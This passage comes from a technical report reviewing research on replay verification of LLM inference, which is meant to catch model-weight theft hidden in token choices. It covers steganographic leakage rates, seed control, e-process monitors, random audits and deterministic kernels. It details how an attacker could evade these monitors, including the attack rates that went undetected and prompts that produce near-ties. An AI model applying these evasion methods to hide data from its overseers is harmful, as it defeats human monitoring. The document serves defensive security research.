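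For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best settings left less than 0.5% of the information, with a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. The paper concludes from this that theft would take about 200 times as long. In separate tests with three of the models and prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, performance fell slightly as the prompts got longer.

A thief who could send any token in the vocabulary could leak about 16 bits per token. The 0.5% is a share of that maximum, or 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, the thief in the running scenario could take out 5 GB a day, so the full weights would take 200 days to leave instead of one.

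That comparison overstates the benefit of replay, since a simple perplexity filter would already stop a thief who used all 16 bits. The fairer comparison is with a thief who stays within the entropy of normal text. Karvonen and colleagues measured a cross-entropy for Qwen3-30B-A3B of about 0.39 bits per token, though they used a different set of prompts, so the comparison is rough. Replay still slows that thief substantially. The theft takes about five times longer, 200 days instead of 41, and would take about twelve times longer for text with 1 bit of entropy per token.

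The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01%, but its introduction gives $10^{-2}$, which would be 1% if taken as a plain number. The abstract is right, because the paper's graphs plot the rate in per cent, where $10^{-2}$ means 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. At that rate, about one 500-token response in 20 contains a false alarm, whereas at 1% nearly every one would.

Even the lower rate would produce 50 million false alarms a day in the running scenario if the operator replayed everything, so a single dangerous token isn't enough to accuse anyone. The estimate is also based on few cases, because the experiment produced at most 250,000 tokens per model, and 0.01% of that is 25 tokens.

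### A quota for suspicious tokens

The 0.5% figure assumes that suspicious tokens stay rare. In the main result, fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens were suspicious, which adds at most 0.015 bits per token to the total. But a thief could deliberately produce many more suspicious tokens. If the operator ignored them, the thief could send 3 bits with every token, or about 190 GB a day, and take the full weights in just over five days. The operator therefore also has to count suspicious tokens and react when there are too many.

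A thief who kept to the normal rate of suspicious tokens could still send information by choosing which tokens become suspicious, and the sum leaves this out. At a rate of 0.5%, that choice can carry up to about 0.045 bits per token, three times as much as the contents of the suspicious tokens. Including it raises the total from 0.08 to about 0.125 bits per token and lowers the slowdown from 200 times to about 130. This doesn't undermine the method, but the published figure isn't quite the worst case.

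The choice of prompts is a larger uncertainty. The experiment used ordinary conversations, but the paper's threat model lets an accomplice outside the cluster write the prompts, and some prompts may produce far more near-ties than others. A request for random numbers is the obvious candidate, because so many answers are equally good. In an informal test, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more, at a temperature of zero. Ten attempts produced only two different answers, 269 and 982. This is encouraging, but the test used one prompt, and an accomplice could search through millions. Rinberg and colleagues call the worst case an open question.

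They also suggest reducing the room for hiding data by having the server use a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose between tokens that are nearly tied. This may help less than it seems to, because the server would need a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie, and rounding errors could push a token to either side of it. In the simple case of two tokens, the ambiguous point moves from a gap of zero between their scores to a gap equal to the cut-off, where ambiguous cases should be about as common. Removing the rounding differences would be more effective, and software can do this on identical hardware by always adding numbers in the same order.

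### The security game

The proofs build on the game introduced at the start, in which an attacker inside the cluster tries to send a random string of $n$ bits to an accomplice. The full version has $M$ requests, and the warden can make at most $B_I$ inspections and raise at most $B_A$ alarms. In each round, the accomplice sends a prompt and a seed, and the server replies honestly or dishonestly. The warden wins if it raises an alarm on a dishonest reply without exceeding either limit, or if the accomplice fails to recover the string.

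No warden can play this game perfectly unless it inspects every response. An attacker who puts the whole string into one response escapes inspection with a probability of at least $(M - B_I)/M$, which is 99% if the warden inspects 10 responses out of 1,000. Replaying a sample therefore gives little protection against the theft of something as short as a password. Model weights would take the 50 million responses worked out earlier, so an attacker stealing them has to escape inspection many times.

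### Three theorems about a response

Rinberg and colleagues prove three bounds for responses that the warden inspects. The bounds differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the seed and how far ahead the server can look.

**The known-seed theorem** assumes the least, since it holds even if the server and the accomplice both know the seed and the exact probabilities of every honest response. The warden accepts a response of $\ell$ tokens only if its probability, given the seed, is at least $2^{-\ell r}$, where $r$ is a limit in bits per token. At most $2^{\ell r}$ responses can pass, by the counting argument used earlier for perplexity filters, so choosing one conveys at most $\ell r$ bits. Fixing the seed makes honest responses far more predictable, so the operator can set a much lower limit than with a perplexity filter. The measured 0.08 bits per token is a practical version of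 this bound, and the authors expect a skilled attacker could come close to it.

The theorem also includes a bound on the false-alarm rate:

$$\alpha \le |V|^{\ell} \cdot 2^{-\ell r}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $|V| = 2^{16}$ and $r = 0.08$, the right-hand side is about 62,000 for a response of one token, and it grows with every further token. A false-alarm rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the formula says nothing. It drops below 1 only when $r$ is above 16 bits per token, and a limit that loose would not restrict a thief at all. The theorem therefore guarantees that little can leak but not that honest traffic will pass. For that, an operator has to rely on measurements like those in the experiment.

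The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. As a simplification, they also assume that the warden accepts exactly one token at most positions and $q$ tokens at the remaining share $p$, which are scattered independently. The experiments suggest $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$, meaning that 2% of positions are two-way near-ties.

**The limited-search theorem** assumes the server can explore only a limited number of alternative responses before it commits to one. An operator could enforce this limit by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. The server can then find a response with slightly more near-ties than usual, but not one full of them. The bound is $(p + \delta)\log_2 q$ bits per token, where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. With the values above, the bound is just over 0.02 bits per token.

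**The one-pass theorem** is stricter. The server receives the random numbers for each token only after it has committed to the previous one, and it can't go back. This should produce a lower bound, because the server can't plan around near-ties that it hasn't reached yet. But the printed formula,

$$r' = \log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, gives about 0.86 bits per token. That is 43 times the limit from the limited-search theorem, although the server has less freedom.

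The formula gives the wrong answer when there are no near-ties. In that case $p$ is zero and nothing can leak, but for $q = 2$ the formula gives 1 bit per token.

The error seems to come from confusing a random symbol with a wrong one. In the proof, the server controls 2% of the symbols and the seed determines the other 98%, which look random to an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. With two possible symbols, a random one is right half the time, so the accomplice receives the intended symbol 51% of the time and the wrong one 49% of the time. The formula treats the 98% as always wrong. But symbols that are wrong 98% of the time are nearly as informative as symbols that are wrong 2% of the time, because the accomplice can swap each one for the other.

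The channel that the proof describes has a capacity of $1 - h(0.49)$, or about 0.0003 bits per token. The printed figure of 0.86 is still a valid upper limit in this case, but it is too high to be useful. With the corrected figure, this would be the strongest protection in the paper. The server's inability to look ahead matters, because a server that knew in advance where the near-ties would fall could approach 0.02 bits per token.

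The table applies all these rates to the running scenario.

| Case | Bits per token | Data per day | Full weights | Weights shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens allowed | 16 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Perfect imitation of Qwen3-30B-A3B's text, no replay | 0.39 | 24 GB | 41 days | 2.6 days |
| Replay, measured bound | 0.08 | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| Limited-search theorem | 0.02 | 1.25 GB | 800 days | 50 days |
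| One-pass theorem, corrected | 0.0003 | 18 MB | About 150 years | About 9.5 years |

The last two rows depend on near-ties occurring independently at 2% of positions. According to the paper, an attacker might be able to make near-ties cluster or choose prompts that produce more of them. The measured bound is therefore the safest of the three replay figures for planning. Its 12.5 days for compressed weights is still short, so an operator would also need an egress cap and a security team that responds within days.

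### What the operator has to trust

These numbers are for an intruder who controls only the servers that run the model. Replay also depends on several other components, each of which can fail differently.

The verifier has to run the right code. If an intruder controls it, tampered responses pass and the operator is worse off than with no verifier, because the clean reports are false. The verifier is easier to protect than the production servers, since it can be slow, simple and nearly disconnected from other systems. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protected hardware, several verifiers run by separate teams, or a copy of the code from before the intruder got in. The last option works only if the operator knows when the intrusion began.

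The log has to record what actually left the cluster. Replay can't check responses that an intruder sends without logging them. An intruder who can falsify the log can also send stolen data to an accomplice and record the honest response in its place, so that the replay matches. Cryptographic fingerprints can reveal changes made to an entry after the gateway writes it, especially if other systems keep copies of the fingerprints, but they can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. The gateway should therefore log the bytes it sends out rather than rely on the server's report.

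The reference model has to be genuine. If an intruder alters the master copy of the weights, the production server and the verifier will both run the altered model, and their outputs will match. The proposed protection is a second register of fingerprints, with an entry for every version of the model.

The thief must not be able to predict or influence which responses the verifier will check. Otherwise, the thief can behave honestly in those and put the stolen data in the rest, where a bound on the checked responses doesn't apply.

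The verifier holds a complete copy of the weights, so the operator must also prevent it from leaking them. This is one of the easier conditions to meet. The verifier only needs to send out its verdicts, so the operator can set an extremely low cap on its outbound data.

Every response needs a matching request, because without one there is no prompt to replay. The gateway has to block any message that lacks a request, as in the pairing check described earlier. Finally, the servers must have no side channels, because replay compares only tokens. A correct response would get a perfect score even if its timing carried a message.

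### Who chooses the seed

The seed can come from the user, the server or the gateway, and the choice largely determines whether replay works.

If the server chooses the seed, an intruder who controls the server can pick a seed whose response encodes stolen data and log it truthfully, so every token matches on replay. Choosing among 1,024 seeds could leak up to 10 bits per response, as much as the ten near-ties in the 500-token example. With more seeds, the limit rises towards the entropy of the text, which is also the limit without replay. An intruder who can restart a response until a suitable seed comes up can leak data in the same way, so the gateway also has to limit and log retries.

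Letting the user choose the seed is less harmful, but the user may be the thief's accomplice. The known-seed theorem still applies, because it counts the accepted responses for any given seed. But the measured 0.08 bits is an average over ordinary requests, and an accomplice could look for combinations of prompt and seed that produce many near-ties.

Rinberg and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about who controls the seeds. In their security game, the accomplice can choose them, as a worst case, but in the appendix on trust assumptions they state that the attacker can't influence them. In line with the appendix, they recommend that operators not let users set seeds. The gateway, or another trusted machine, should generate a long random seed for each request and combine it with a secret key before use, so that nobody can work out the random numbers in advance. For the stronger theorems,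 the seed must also be too long for the server to pass to the accomplice within the response. The one-pass theorem also requires a trusted machine to supply the random numbers token by token. This takes little computation compared with running the model, but the trusted machine would have to take part in generating every token.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed, because a customer can't check a response without knowing it. That is sensible for an openly available model, whose weights nobody needs to steal. But the operator of a secret model should keep the seed private, and its customers couldn't run the check anyway without the weights. Customers of open models can also request a temperature of zero, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a seed. However, a dishonest provider could behave well only at that setting.

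### Speculative decoding

Both teams tested only the case where a single model generates one token at a time. Many commercial services instead use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. This can make generation two to three times faster.

In a common version of speculative decoding, the large model either accepts a token proposed by the draft model, rejects it and draws a replacement from adjusted probabilities, or adds an extra token after accepting the whole batch. Each case involves a different random draw, so the verifier needs to know which one produced each token. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record this for every token. The verifier would then run both models over the response and score each token under the rule for its recorded case. Running the draft model would add little computation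 because it is small.

The record would come from a server that an intruder may control, so the verifier would need to check it too. Otherwise, the intruder could claim whichever rule made a chosen token look honest. The verifier should usually be able to check it, since the seed and the two models' scores determine whether the large model accepts a proposal. But these decisions can also be near-ties, and neither team has measured how many would be.

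Some versions of speculative decoding are less secure because they accept any token proposed by the draft model if the large model assigns it a high enough probability, even if the large model would have generated a different token. Rinberg and colleagues note that this could increase the amount of data a thief can send out, unless the verifier also replays the draft model's proposals.

The verifier has to reproduce the production system's exact sampling code, because a small difference can make an honest server look as if it used the wrong seed. For example, Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, skips the random draw when filtering out unlikely tokens leaves only one candidate. A verifier that makes the draw anyway moves one step ahead in the sequence of random numbers, so its later draws no longer match the server's. The operator also has to update the verifier whenever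 its engineers change the sampling code.

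## Choosing what to replay and when to raise an alarm

Even a verifier that reproduces the production system's sampling code exactly will flag some legitimate tokens. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, replaying everything would produce the 50 million false flags a day mentioned earlier. The operator therefore has to decide which responses to replay and how much evidence should trigger an alarm.

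### Random audits

An operator can notice a large theft by replaying a tiny share of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues treat each replayed message as a random draw from a pool in which a fraction $p$ of messages contain stolen data. To be confident, with probability $c$, of including at least $k$ such messages, the operator replays the smallest number $n$ that satisfies

$$\Pr(X \ge k) \ge c, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p)$$

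If 1% of messages contain stolen data, replaying 460 messages gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and replaying 12,460 gives a 99% chance of including at least 100. Neither number depends on how many messages the cluster sends, so the fraction that must be replayed falls as a service grows.

At 2 KB per message, the running scenario has 500 million messages a day. The table shows how many messages the operator must replay each day for about 1,000 of them to contain stolen data. It assumes that messages with stolen data contain nothing else, which makes the theft as fast as possible for a given share of the traffic.

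| Messages with stolen data | Time to exfiltrate full weights | Replays per day | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 10,000 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 100 days | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 1 million | 0.2% |

A thief must not be able to predict which responses will be replayed. The simplest precaution is to have the verification server choose at random after the gateway has logged the response, so that no choice exists to be discovered beforehand. Rinberg and colleagues think that drawing the sample inside a chip's protected area would almost certainly be enough.

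The arrangement has been compared to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which a single guard could see any inmate without being seen. Such a design deters people with something to lose, such as an accomplice whose paid account is in a real name. It probably deters a foreign intelligence agency less, though the agency would still lose its access to the server.

Random audits are unlikely to catch a theft that fits into a few messages. A 100 KB document would fill only 50 messages of 2 KB, and an audit that replays 0.02% of traffic would have about a 1% chance of including one of them. Model weights, even shrunk 16-fold, would fill 31 million messages, and the same audit would replay about 6,000 of them.

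Replaying a message that contains stolen data doesn't guarantee that the audit will detect the theft. A thief who hides less data in each message has to use more messages, so the audit will include many of them, but each will look almost normal.

### Adding up evidence across responses

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues (October 2026) combine many weak signals over time using an e-process, a running evidence score that tends not to grow on honest traffic, however long it runs. An ordinary statistical test is poorly suited to this because, if the security team reruns a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every new response, honest traffic will eventually set it off.

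The verifier first reduces each response to seven yes-or-no events, each with its own threshold. At every token mismatch, it computes the margin, the gap between the two highest totals at that position. An event occurs if any mismatch in the response has a margin that reaches the event's threshold. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lowest threshold was zero and the other six ranged from 0.05 to 2.3. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.207 with seed A and 0.007 with seed B, so a mismatch would trigger three events with seed A but only the zero-threshold event with seed B.

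On honest traffic, mismatches become much rarer as the margin widens. About 10% to 40% of tokens with the narrowest margins were mismatches, compared with under 0.1% of those with the widest.

The next step is to measure how often honest responses trigger each event. The team used 125 honest responses per model to set the thresholds and another 125 to count the events. A count from a sample this small could be too low by chance, so the monitor uses a cautious upper bound, $q^+$, in place of the measured rate. If three of the 125 responses trigger an event, the measured rate is 2.4% but the bound is about 10%. If none do, the bound is still 5.6%.

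Monitoring then starts with an evidence score of 1 for each event. After every response, the monitor multiplies the score by

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda_j\,(A_j - q^+)$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if response $j$ triggered the event and 0 if it didn't. The stake $\lambda_j$ controls how far the score moves. The monitor sets it from earlier responses only, using an estimate $\hat r_j$ of how often the event has been occurring:

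$$\hat r_j = \frac{S_{j-1} + \tfrac12}{j}, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\hat r_j - q^+}{q^+(1-q^+)}$$

Here $S_{j-1}$ is the number of earlier responses that triggered the event. The monitor keeps $\lambda_j$ between 0 and $0.5/q^+$, so a single response can at most halve the score. The table follows one event with $q^+ = 0.1$, so the stake $\lambda_j$ can be at most 5.

| Response | Event? | Estimated rate | Stake | Factor | Evidence |
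|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 4.44 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 5 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 5 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.63 | 5 | 5.5 | 75.6 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.70 | 5 | 5.5 | 416 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.75 | 5 | 5.5 | 2,287 |

If none of the responses had triggered the event, the score would have dropped to 0.42 after four responses and stayed there, because the stake falls to zero once the estimated rate is no higher than the bound.

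The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. In the table, one score reaches 2,287 by the sixth response, which is enough to bring the average to about 327 even if the other six are close to zero. With averaging, the operator doesn't have to guess which margins a thief's mismatches will have.

### Why false alarms stay below 1%

Suppose honest responses trigger the event exactly 10% of the time. With a stake of 5, the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the score stays the same on average. If honest responses trigger the event less often, the score shrinks on average. The monitor is like a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $200 is at most one in 200, no matter how long the game lasts. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false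 alarm to 0.5%.

The calibration could also have produced a bound below the true honest rate. The team set the bounds so that the chance of this happening to any of the seven is at most another 0.5%. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over the monitor's whole life, even if someone checks it after every response.

The guarantee requires future traffic to resemble the calibration traffic, with the same model, chips, software and mix of prompts. If the software or the mix of prompts changes, honest responses may trigger more events than before, so the operator has to recalibrate. Each new monitor has its own 1% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who recalibrated weekly could expect up to one false alarm every two years.

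The calibration responses must also come from a period when the server was definitely honest. If the theft had already begun, the mismatches it caused would become part of the baseline, as with the traffic monitors described earlier.

The operator still has to decide which responses to pool. A thief might use one customer's account, one chip or a small part of every response, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no single way of pooling suits every case. If one server in 1,000 is compromised, only 0.1% of responses across the cluster will show tampering, but all the responses from that server could show it. Replaying 250 responses a day from each of 1,000 servers would cover only 0.05% of the traffic.

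Running a thousand monitors gives many more chances for a false alarm. If the monitors share one calibration, the operator can compensate by raising the alarm level from 200 to 200,000. In the example above, reaching the higher level would take only about four more responses that trigger the event, because the evidence multiplies with each one.

### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers. Both know the model's scores for every token and how the detector works, but only one has the sampling seed, so only that one can tell which token the replay will produce.

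In every test, the monitor caught the attacker who did not have the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. This attacker sent about 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with a mismatch | Median responses to alarm, attacker without the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 |
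| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 |

The third column shows why the monitor needs margins. On three of the models, at least three-quarters of honest responses contain a mismatch, so a monitor that only checked whether a response had any mismatch could barely detect an increase in mismatches.

The attacker with the seed was much harder to catch. The team tested this attacker at three rates on each model and recorded how often the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses.

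| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.0069 bits per token | 46% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 2% at 0.0464 |

On Qwen3-32B, the median time to an alarm was 85 responses at the middle rate and 30 at the highest. The two models at the bottom of the table are mixture-of-experts models. Honest servers running them produce more mismatches at wide margins, which raises the calibrated bounds and makes an attacker's mismatches stand out less. The paper does not attribute the difference to the mixture-of-experts design itself, because the four models also differ in other ways, including the software that runs them.

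The noise depends on both the model and the system that runs it, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrate each combination separately. An operator who reduced the noise might catch attacks that the monitor missed here. But the team generated responses one at a time, and a busy commercial service would probably be noisier.

These results support keeping the seed on a machine the attacker doesn't control. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the seed alone, because the attacker without the seed also sent data several times faster.

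Both attackers also relied on an accomplice who received token probabilities through the API. Anthropic's API doesn't provide these, and Google is phasing out the relevant settings for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding the probabilities would stop the two attackers as tested, but other attackers might still leak data without them, at a lower rate.

### How much weight the tests can bear

The detection percentage for each setting comes from 1,000 streams of 250 responses. The team generated only one response to each of 250 prompts and built the streams by drawing from those responses at random, with repeats. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows whether the result depends on the order of the responses or on a few unusual ones, but it can't show how the monitor would do on new prompts or on another day.

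None of the 1,000 honest streams set off an alarm, but they all reuse the same 250 responses, so they are weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The mathematical proof is better evidence, provided its assumptions hold. With the honest responses in their original order, the highest score on any model was about 1.2, far below the 200 needed for an alarm.

Every response in the attacked streams contained stolen data. In a real theft, perhaps only some responses would contain it, and the evidence would then build up more slowly or not at all. Using a separate monitor for each server or account helps because honest responses from other servers or accounts then don't dilute the evidence.

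The paper also compares the monitor with the earlier classifier, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. When set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, the classifier never caught the attacker without the seed, but it raised an alarm on every honest stream in the same test. The attacker chose only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the classifier labels suspicious at worst. In honest streams, rounding errors occasionally produced a low-ranked token, which triggered the alarm.

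This comparison puts the classifier at a disadvantage. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, and explicitly left the operator to decide how to combine such tokens. A stream of 250 Qwen3-30B-A3B responses has about 70,000 tokens, so an operator should expect seven false flags even at a rate of one per 10,000 tokens. A fairer test would have used a rule that compares the number of suspicious tokens with an honest baseline. The classifier also has a different main purpose, which is to limit how much can leave undetected.

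### What the missed attacks could carry

The fastest attack that the monitor missed completely on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked 0.0304 bits per token. If every response in the running scenario leaked at that rate, about 1.9 GB would leave each day. The full weights would take about 530 days to leak, or 33 days if they were compressed 16-fold. The measured bound for replay allows 200 days and 12.5 days, so the tested attacker leaked data at less than half the rate that the bound allows.

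Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or nine 2 KB messages, so a monitor that needs hundreds of responses before it can raise an alarm can't prevent the leak.

For weights, 250 responses is a very short test. An operator who replays 0.02% of traffic checks 100,000 responses a day, or 3.3 million in 33 days. If a theft makes an event occur at a rate $r$ above its bound $q^+$, the logarithm of the evidence grows with each response by an average of up to

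$$r \ln\frac{r}{q^+} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q^+}$$

Suppose the bound is 10% and the theft raises the event's rate to 12%. The evidence then grows by only about 0.2% per response, far too slowly to show in a test of 250 responses. But this growth compounds, so the alarm would probably come after several thousand responses, or an hour or two of audits.

If the rate stays at or below the bound, however, the evidence has no lasting tendency to grow, and more monitoring won't help. A run of 250 responses can't always distinguish this case from slow growth. Part of the problem is the small calibration sample. With 12,500 calibration responses and the same measured rate of 2.4%, the bound would be just under 3% instead of about 10%. The cluster produces that many responses in about two seconds, so enlarging the calibration sample is the easiest improvement available.

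More calibration can't expose an attacker whose responses trigger all seven events as often as honest ones do. The operator needs less noise, a seed the server can't see, or a more informative measurement to detect such an attacker. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to try an e-process that uses the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, which measures how implausible each token was rather than only whether a margin exceeded a threshold.

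### Conformal calibration

The same three researchers have written a companion paper about the false-alarm rate for individual tokens, *A Conformal Layer for Fixed-Seed LLM Inference Verification*. It is due to appear at IEEE's International Workshop on Information Forensics and Security in December 2026.

Conformal calibration compares a new score with the scores of known honest examples. *GridAnchor* (2026), which uses the method to check claims by AI agents that manage energy systems, gives the standard formula. If $s$ is the new score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the honest scores, then

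$$p = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge s\}|}{n + 1}$$

For example, if four of 999 honest calibration tokens score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Flagging every token with $p$ at or below 0.5% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, whatever the distribution of scores. This requires only that the new token, if honest, is exchangeable with the calibration tokens, meaning its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

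The companion paper applies this idea separately to tokens with different levels of entropy, so that each group has the same false-alarm rate. With a single threshold, the average rate can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of tokens are predictable and never cause false alarms, while the other 10% cause them at a rate of 0.1%, the average is 0.01%, but a customer who asks for unpredictable text would see ten times that rate.

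*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar distortion in an unrelated test of four language models. One model seemed immune to a problem only because the other three had loosened the shared threshold. Giving each model its own threshold removed this apparent immunity but not the problem, which came from a change in the models' behaviour after calibration. Similarly, separate groups would not protect a verifier from a change in its traffic.

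Each group also needs enough honest tokens, because with $n$ of them the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 honest tokens per group. The roughly 71,000 calibration tokens the team collected for Qwen3-30B-A3B would fill seven such groups.

The companion paper adds a test for whole responses, but it controls the error rate only for a single look at a fixed amount of data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, testing 100,000 replayed responses a day would produce up to 1,000 false alarms. It therefore seems better to use this test to choose which responses an analyst should read first, and the e-process to decide when to raise the alarm.

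### After an alarm

How much data leaves before an alarm depends heavily on how soon the operator replays responses. Suppose an attacker without the seed tampers with every response at the rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would leak 7.5 GB a day in the running scenario. If the operator spreads 100,000 replays evenly over the day, 14 of them take about 12 seconds, and roughly 1 MB leaves in that time. If the operator replays the day's sample overnight, the attacker may get the full 7.5 GB.

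An alarm from the e-process means that responses no longer match the honest baseline. A theft, a faulty chip or a software update could each cause this, so the first step is to find out which responses don't match. The operator can replay many more responses and sort the results by server, software version and customer. If the mismatches began on every server within minutes of an update, the update is the likely cause.

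Rinberg and colleagues suggest a range of responses for the operator to match to the strength of the evidence. The mildest is to slow down the affected accounts or chips in proportion to how many suspicious tokens they produce. This slows any theft while customers keep their service, and the operator can easily reverse it. An accomplice could get around a limit on one account by opening others, so account limits need identity checks.

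If a machine keeps producing suspicious output, the operator can isolate it and examine its code and access records. Staff can also contact the customers involved, since an unusual but legitimate use may explain the mismatches. Related alarms on several systems warrant a full incident response, in which the operator freezes accounts, preserves logs and replaces encryption keys. Replacing the keys is sensible even if the theft looks slow, because they are so small that they could already have been stolen.

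A stricter option is to hold every response until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails. This would require replaying all the traffic and would make customers wait. With one false flag per 10,000 tokens, about 10% of honest 1,000-token responses would fail. An operator might accept this for a few suspect servers during an investigation, but probably not for the whole cluster all the time.

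Investigations also expose customers' conversations to the security team. To limit this, Rinberg and colleagues propose counting each account's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes at regular intervals. Analysts would look more closely at an account only if its count exceeded a level set in advance.

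## Exact reproduction, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

An operator needs thresholds, evidence scores and calibration samples only because honest servers sometimes produce tokens that the replay doesn't. Deterministic software aims to make honest runs always give the same text, so that a single mismatch would prove a fault or a theft. Other methods leave the software unchanged and add evidence that the model ran correctly, such as fingerprints of its internal numbers, cryptographic proofs or a signed statement from the chip.

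Most of these methods were designed to catch a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than it advertises. A weight thief can run the right model and leak the weights through its choice among plausible outputs, so a method closes this covert channel only if it removes that choice.

### Why identical runs differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

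A graphics chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the best way to split them depends on how much other work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a row of four numbers. If the chip has only this row to add up, the software uses two processors to save time and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four rows, each processor takes whole rows, and the sum for the first row becomes $((a+b)+c)+d$. One customer's scores can therefore change slightly because three other customers sent requests at the same moment.

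An older explanation for the variation was that processors finish in an unpredictable order. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), found that language models rarely use the operation that would cause this, and attributed most of the variation to changing server load. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes the operation as uncommon. This helps a verifier because software that always adds in the same order removes the main cause.

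In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can also change which parts of the model process a token, because some designs limit how many tokens each part can take at once. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this.

Small differences add up over a long response. Karvonen and colleagues recount that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter model at temperature zero and got 80 different responses.

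### Deterministic kernels and their cost

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip. A batch-invariant kernel splits and adds each customer's numbers in the same way no matter how many requests it handles at once. It is slower because no single way of splitting the work is efficient at both low and high load.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a popular program for serving models, took 34% longer on average in its deterministic mode. Thinking Machines Lab's first version had a slowdown of 61.5%.
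- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together on SGLang. When one of them required deterministic output, the speed of the whole batch fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.
- Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step for 32 requests at 88.4 milliseconds, up from 19.4. On the large models they tested, throughput fell by up to 74%, which an operator would need almost four times as many chips to make up.

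Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, avoids most of this slowdown. It pads every batch to the same size during generation, so the ordinary fast kernels always split the work the same way, which cuts the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. Gond and colleagues instead generate text at full speed, recompute it in fixed-size blocks and go back to the last matching token if anything differs. Their system saves the most when few requests need deterministic output. A defence against theft would lose that saving because it has to cover every request, since a thief would use any that were exempt.

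Support for batch invariance is wide but incomplete. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. It lists chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and tested models including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and several other mixture-of-experts models. vLLM also supports the feature on Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang's version launched in September 2025 without support for mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

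Replay verification also needs kernels that give the same results when generating a response as when rereading it, which ordinary users rarely care about. The server generates one token at a time, while the verifier reads the whole response in a single prefill pass, and the two can use different arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared generation with prefill at 384 positions in each of two small models, counting a match only if every bit of every score agreed. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it.

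| Software and mode | Exact matches, Llama3.1-8B | Exact matches, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

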